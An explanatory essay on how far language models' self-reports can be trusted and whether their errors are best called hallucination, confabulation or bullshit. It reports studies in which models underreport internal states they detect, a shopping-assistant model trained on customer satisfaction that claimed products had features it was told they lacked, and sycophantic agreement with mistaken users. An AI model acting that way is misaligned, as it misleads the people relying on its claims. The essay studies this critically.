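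Zou, Sun and colleagues argue in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the model's report depends on that change. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked small models where it was. The models chose the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing, which they could not have done by detecting only that something was unusual. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, and the models also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of the trials without one.

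A model's denials may partly reflect its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Post-training removed the false alarms. When the researchers disabled the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Post-training apparently taught the model to tell when an injection was present, but also made it less likely to report what it detected.

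Other states go unreported even when they affect behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) injected patterns associated with pain into a model and reports that they changed what the model did and could still be read from the network where it formed its answer. The model could also learn to name them without error. Without that training, it hardly ever reported them more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

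### Which self-reports can be relied on

Reporting a planted word is still far from explaining a decision. The closest evidence comes from Plunkett and co-authors (summarised by Singh and colleagues), who trained models to make choices by giving randomly chosen weights to different features. The models then reported those weights accurately, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's subjects got this kind of question wrong. Binder and co-authors likewise found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first model's behaviour. In both cases the models described lasting habits. They may have stored this knowledge during training, and it needn't help them observe what caused a particular answer.

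A model's account of its reasoning is most dependable when its value doesn't depend on whether it describes how the model actually reached the answer. For example, a reader can check a written proof or calculation line by line, and a sound proof stays sound even if the model found the result in some other way. When the steps can't be checked, a model that says in its reasoning trace that it took an answer from a professor's hint is probably right about that, but the lack of such an admission is poor evidence that no hint played a part.

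An explanation that the model gives after a quick answer deserves the least trust, because it may be only the usual explanation for that kind of answer, such as "I carried the one" for addition. Users can still test such an explanation. If an assistant recommends the first of two flights and cites its lower price, the user can reverse the list in a new conversation and ask again. If the assistant now recommends the other flight, the price was not the deciding reason.

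## Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit: which word fits

In *Output first*, the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt describes a case in which he asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth. It gives him what look like five references, but none of the articles exists. Most people would call these references hallucinations, some doctors would call them confabulations, and several philosophers would call them bullshit. Each word compares the model to a person who goes wrong in a particular way, so each suggests a different cause and remedy.

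### What the words mean for people

Hallucinations are "perceptual experiences that lack a sensory stimulus", a definition quoted in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024). Some people with schizophrenia hear voices, and healthy people can also hallucinate, for example after a bereavement.

Doctors use "confabulation" for a false memory that a patient produces without meaning to deceive, typically after brain damage. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital might describe going to the office yesterday. The patient believes the story and may stick to it when others object. Researchers also use the word more widely, including for healthy people's false explanations of their own choices, and have not agreed on a definition.

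The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term with his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. The statement might be true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false", but that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". In this example, the politician wants the town to think the remark is sincere.

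"Hallucination" implies that a language model perceives things. "Confabulation" implies that it fills gaps in its memory without noticing, and "bullshit" implies that it doesn't care whether what it writes is true.

### Perceiving something that isn't there

Pantsar and Fabry conclude that chatbots can't hallucinate, because there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. They add that hallucinations happen during perception, whereas a chatbot makes its mistakes while producing language, which is a kind of action.

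This is right about Wyatt's references, since ChatGPT didn't see a nonexistent journal page. "Hallucination" fits better when a model describes a dog that isn't in a photograph, but "misperception" would be closer because the model has a photograph to work from.

KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* defends "hallucination" on the grounds that a person who hallucinates believes what they see, so someone who panics and points at an imaginary deer in the road isn't bullshitting. The article then argues that everything a language model writes is a hallucination and that most of it just happens to be true, as a person who constantly hallucinated oases would sometimes be right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, in which a model produces true and false statements by the same process. But if the word covers every statement, it can't pick out the false ones. "Happens to be true" is also misleading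 when a model gives Einstein's birthday correctly every time, because it learned the date in training.

Some doctors have a different objection to the word, which is that using it for AI is stigmatising. According to AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, the physician Teva Brender shared this view and agreed that the word "should be abandoned". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the word may make the model seem human, but kept using it. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that companies like the word because it disguises a weakness in their products. They give no evidence for this, and researchers used the word long before companies sold chatbots.

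### Filling a gap in memory

Brender was replying to a letter from Joseph Thornton and two co-authors, who wanted to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". Thornton's example was citing references that don't exist. The technology journalist Benj Edwards made a similar case in 2023. He conceded that ChatGPT doesn't work like a brain but argued that "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work".

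The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also prefers "confabulation". He thinks these errors make models more like people, who also reconstruct their memories instead of retrieving stored copies and often get details wrong without noticing. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, likewise cite research showing that healthy people inadvertently make up details when they tell a story. They consider "confabulation" a more neutral word than "hallucination".

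Pantsar and Fabry reply that a false memory concerns a person's own past, and that chatbots have no personal experiences to misremember. They also argue that people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and that nothing suggests chatbots do this. In the abstract of the version published in the journal *Synthese* in 2026, they criticise only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting", which they call the two most popular metaphors.

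Their objection works against a strict clinical use of the word but is weaker against Hinton's comparison. A network stores facts in the same adjustable numbers it uses for everything else, so it reconstructs a date rather than looking it up.

The comparison is also less apt because the hospital patient has lost, or never formed, a memory of something they lived through. A model that has never read a person's birthday is more like someone who never learned it. If that someone named a date, we would normally call it a guess, and we would call it a confabulation only if they sincerely thought they remembered it.

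The last implication, that the model doesn't notice the gap, is therefore the most important. It is often false, because several families of models have an internal signal that they don't know something, and this signal affects whether they answer. Chatbots also respond to challenges differently from patients, who may defend their stories. ChatGPT often apologises when a user points out a mistake, but this doesn't show that the model already knew its answer was wrong, because assistants also tend to agree with users who are mistaken.

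### Invention as storytelling

Sui and colleagues go further and argue that confabulation can be valuable. They define it as an impulse to turn the available information into a consistent story, even if that means making up some details. If that is right, false replies should read more like stories than true replies do.

To test this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a story. They then applied it to three collections of dialogues in which each reply was already labelled as hallucinated or not:

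| Collection | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, true |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets, but this is weak evidence about language models. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN mixes people's replies with those of older models such as GPT-2. HaluEval is the only one in which ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated replies, and the difference there was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

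Replies with higher story scores also tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was extremely weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means no relationship). Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that storytelling causes coherence, or that people benefit from reading more story-like replies.

They suggest that invention could help with creative writing, finding new proteins and thinking of legal analogies. This is plausible, because in these cases the user wants something new and can judge or test the result. Someone who asks for existing articles doesn't want anything new, and coherence only makes an invented article harder for them to spot.

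### Not caring about the truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" otherwise.

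Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its developers designed it to write convincing, humanlike text. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the text may be hard bullshit, because it leads readers to think a being with intentions and beliefs wrote it.

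An earlier version of the argument does not depend on whether a machine can intend anything. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023), Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu attribute the intent to the designers, who they say built a system to impress people without taking enough care that its output was true. They say that when ChatGPT gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion, it is behaving exactly as designed.

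Pantsar and Fabry reply that developers' intentions are a separate matter from what a chatbot does, and that there is no evidence OpenAI set out to deceive anyone. They also point out that describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't show that it has any. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which chatbots lack. An actor rehearsing a play also doesn't care whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting.

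Fisher raises a problem for the soft version too. If indifference only means having no attitude to the truth, the wind is also indifferent. We don't accuse it of bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, because it isn't saying anything. Whether a model without intentions says anything is debatable.

Her solution is to define bullshitting by what a system does, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. This definition doesn't require the model to have a mind, and it leaves room for some models to bullshit less than others. When Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, its answer described the onlookers' laughter and his good-natured smile. In November 2023, its answer to the same prompt was that there was no record of such an incident.

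Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but a single prompt is weak evidence, since random sampling might have produced either reply on either occasion. Still, some models do have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, which works as a crude check.

### Rewarding satisfaction and rewarding correct answers

Hicks and colleagues base their argument mostly on next-word prediction. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It argues that this training rewards qualities such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, so that "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes the model towards the truth. That claim is too strong even for human feedback, because a person who notices a false statement can mark the answer down. It is plainly wrong about training in which a program rewards only correct answers.

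Wyatt summarises a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who accept that models sometimes produce bullshit but argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Routledge thinks even prediction tracks the truth indirectly. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet", which also makes the sentence true. Similarly, a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find north.

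A defender of Hicks and colleagues could answer that a compass points north without caring about north, and that human bullshitters are often right. Both points are true, but if "indifferent" only means "unable to care", no training could make a model less indifferent, and the charge of indifference applies equally to a pocket calculator. The charge is more informative if it means that a model's claims don't depend on what is true, or at least on what the model represents as true.

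Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure the second kind of dependence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its internal belief, p. They then record whether it actually claims that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

$$1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where r is the correlation between belief and claim over many statements. Suppose that a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

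| | Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | true, true, false, false | +0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | true, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

An honest model and a lying one both score near 0 on the index because both base their claims on their beliefs. A model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception also scores low, so the index separates honest mistakes from bullshit.

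The researchers also looked at how claims depend on the facts a model has been given. They had small Llama models act as shopping assistants for customers who could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, was told that it didn't, or was told nothing about it. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded customer satisfaction:

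| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

According to Liang and colleagues, the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This supports the bullshit charge against one kind of training but counts against extending it to all language models, because the model's claims depended heavily on the facts before the training. They still depended on them somewhat afterwards, since the model recommended the feature less often when it had information that the product lacked it.

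The experiment didn't test rewards for correct answers, which make a model's answers depend more on what is true. These rewards still encourage guessing if there is no penalty for wrong answers. Such guessing is a kind of indifference to whether the listener can tell knowledge from a guess, rather than indifference to the truth.

Such rewards are also easier to apply to sums than to product recommendations or book reviews. So the same model could care about the truth, in this behavioural sense, much more when it does arithmetic than when it recommends a phone.

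### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

Wyatt proposes looking only at what a model writes, which avoids the question of indifference. On his account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The five invented articles are bullshit because they don't help him find anything to read. In another example, he asks Claude to review a draft paper, and it finds significant flaws he had missed. The review isn't bullshit on Wyatt's account, but Hicks and colleagues count everything a model writes as bullshit.

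This is a sensible way to judge answers, but it loses the distinction that made Frankfurt's concept useful. If a careful librarian misreads a catalogue and sends a reader to the wrong shelf, the directions don't further the reader's search, so they count as bullshit too, although most people would call them a mistake.

Pantsar and Fabry would rather drop all three words, because they think the human mind is the wrong comparison. They prefer plain descriptions such as "inaccurate" and "factually incorrect", partly because some users may take the metaphors literally and believe that chatbots have perceptions or intentions. The worry is reasonable, but they don't show that these words cause the confusion. Technical terms can also lose their literal meaning, and few people think a computer virus is alive.

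Plain terms such as "factually incorrect" also leave out useful information. The phrase covers both a population figure that was once correct and an article that never existed. It also doesn't distinguish errors that change each time a user asks from errors that stay the same. Writers who avoid metaphors would still need names for these differences.

### What to do about an invented reference

Suppose that a student gets one of Wyatt's five references and has to decide whether to trust it. The words would probably lead the student to different expectations:

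| Word | What the student expects | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model misread a source | Gives it better sources |
| Confabulation | The model filled a gap and believes the result | Checks elsewhere and doesn't ask the model |
| Bullshit | The model writes whatever sounds right | Checks every reference or stops using the model |
| Factual error | Nothing in particular about the cause | Checks this reference |

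Hicks and colleagues argued that "hallucination" encourages people to connect models to real sources, and that this hadn't worked well. Fan and colleagues' results with web search showed that it works better now. So the word can suggest a useful remedy even though it explains models' errors wrongly.

"Confabulation" correctly suggests that a model is more likely to make things up about obscure subjects than famous ones. But a student who takes the word to mean that the model can't notice gaps in its knowledge might not tell it that a missing reference is better than an invented one, even though models are more cautious when told that errors will be penalized.

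"Bullshit" is the safest word for this purpose. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies it to a 2023 incident in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for a legal brief and got citations to cases that didn't exist. If the model can't care whether a case is real, the lawyer has to check. But a student who takes the word at face value may throw away four good references because a fifth is invented.

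Willison thought this debate got in the way of a more urgent message, and argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023) that "ChatGPT will lie to you" was a better warning for new users than a lecture on why it really confabulates. "Lie" is the wrong word by Frankfurt's definition, since a liar has to keep track of the truth, but the warning would get the student to look up the article. The warning is less helpful now that models are right much more often, because it doesn't identify which answers most need checking. When a model cites an obscure paper from memory, without a search, that reference should be among the first to check.
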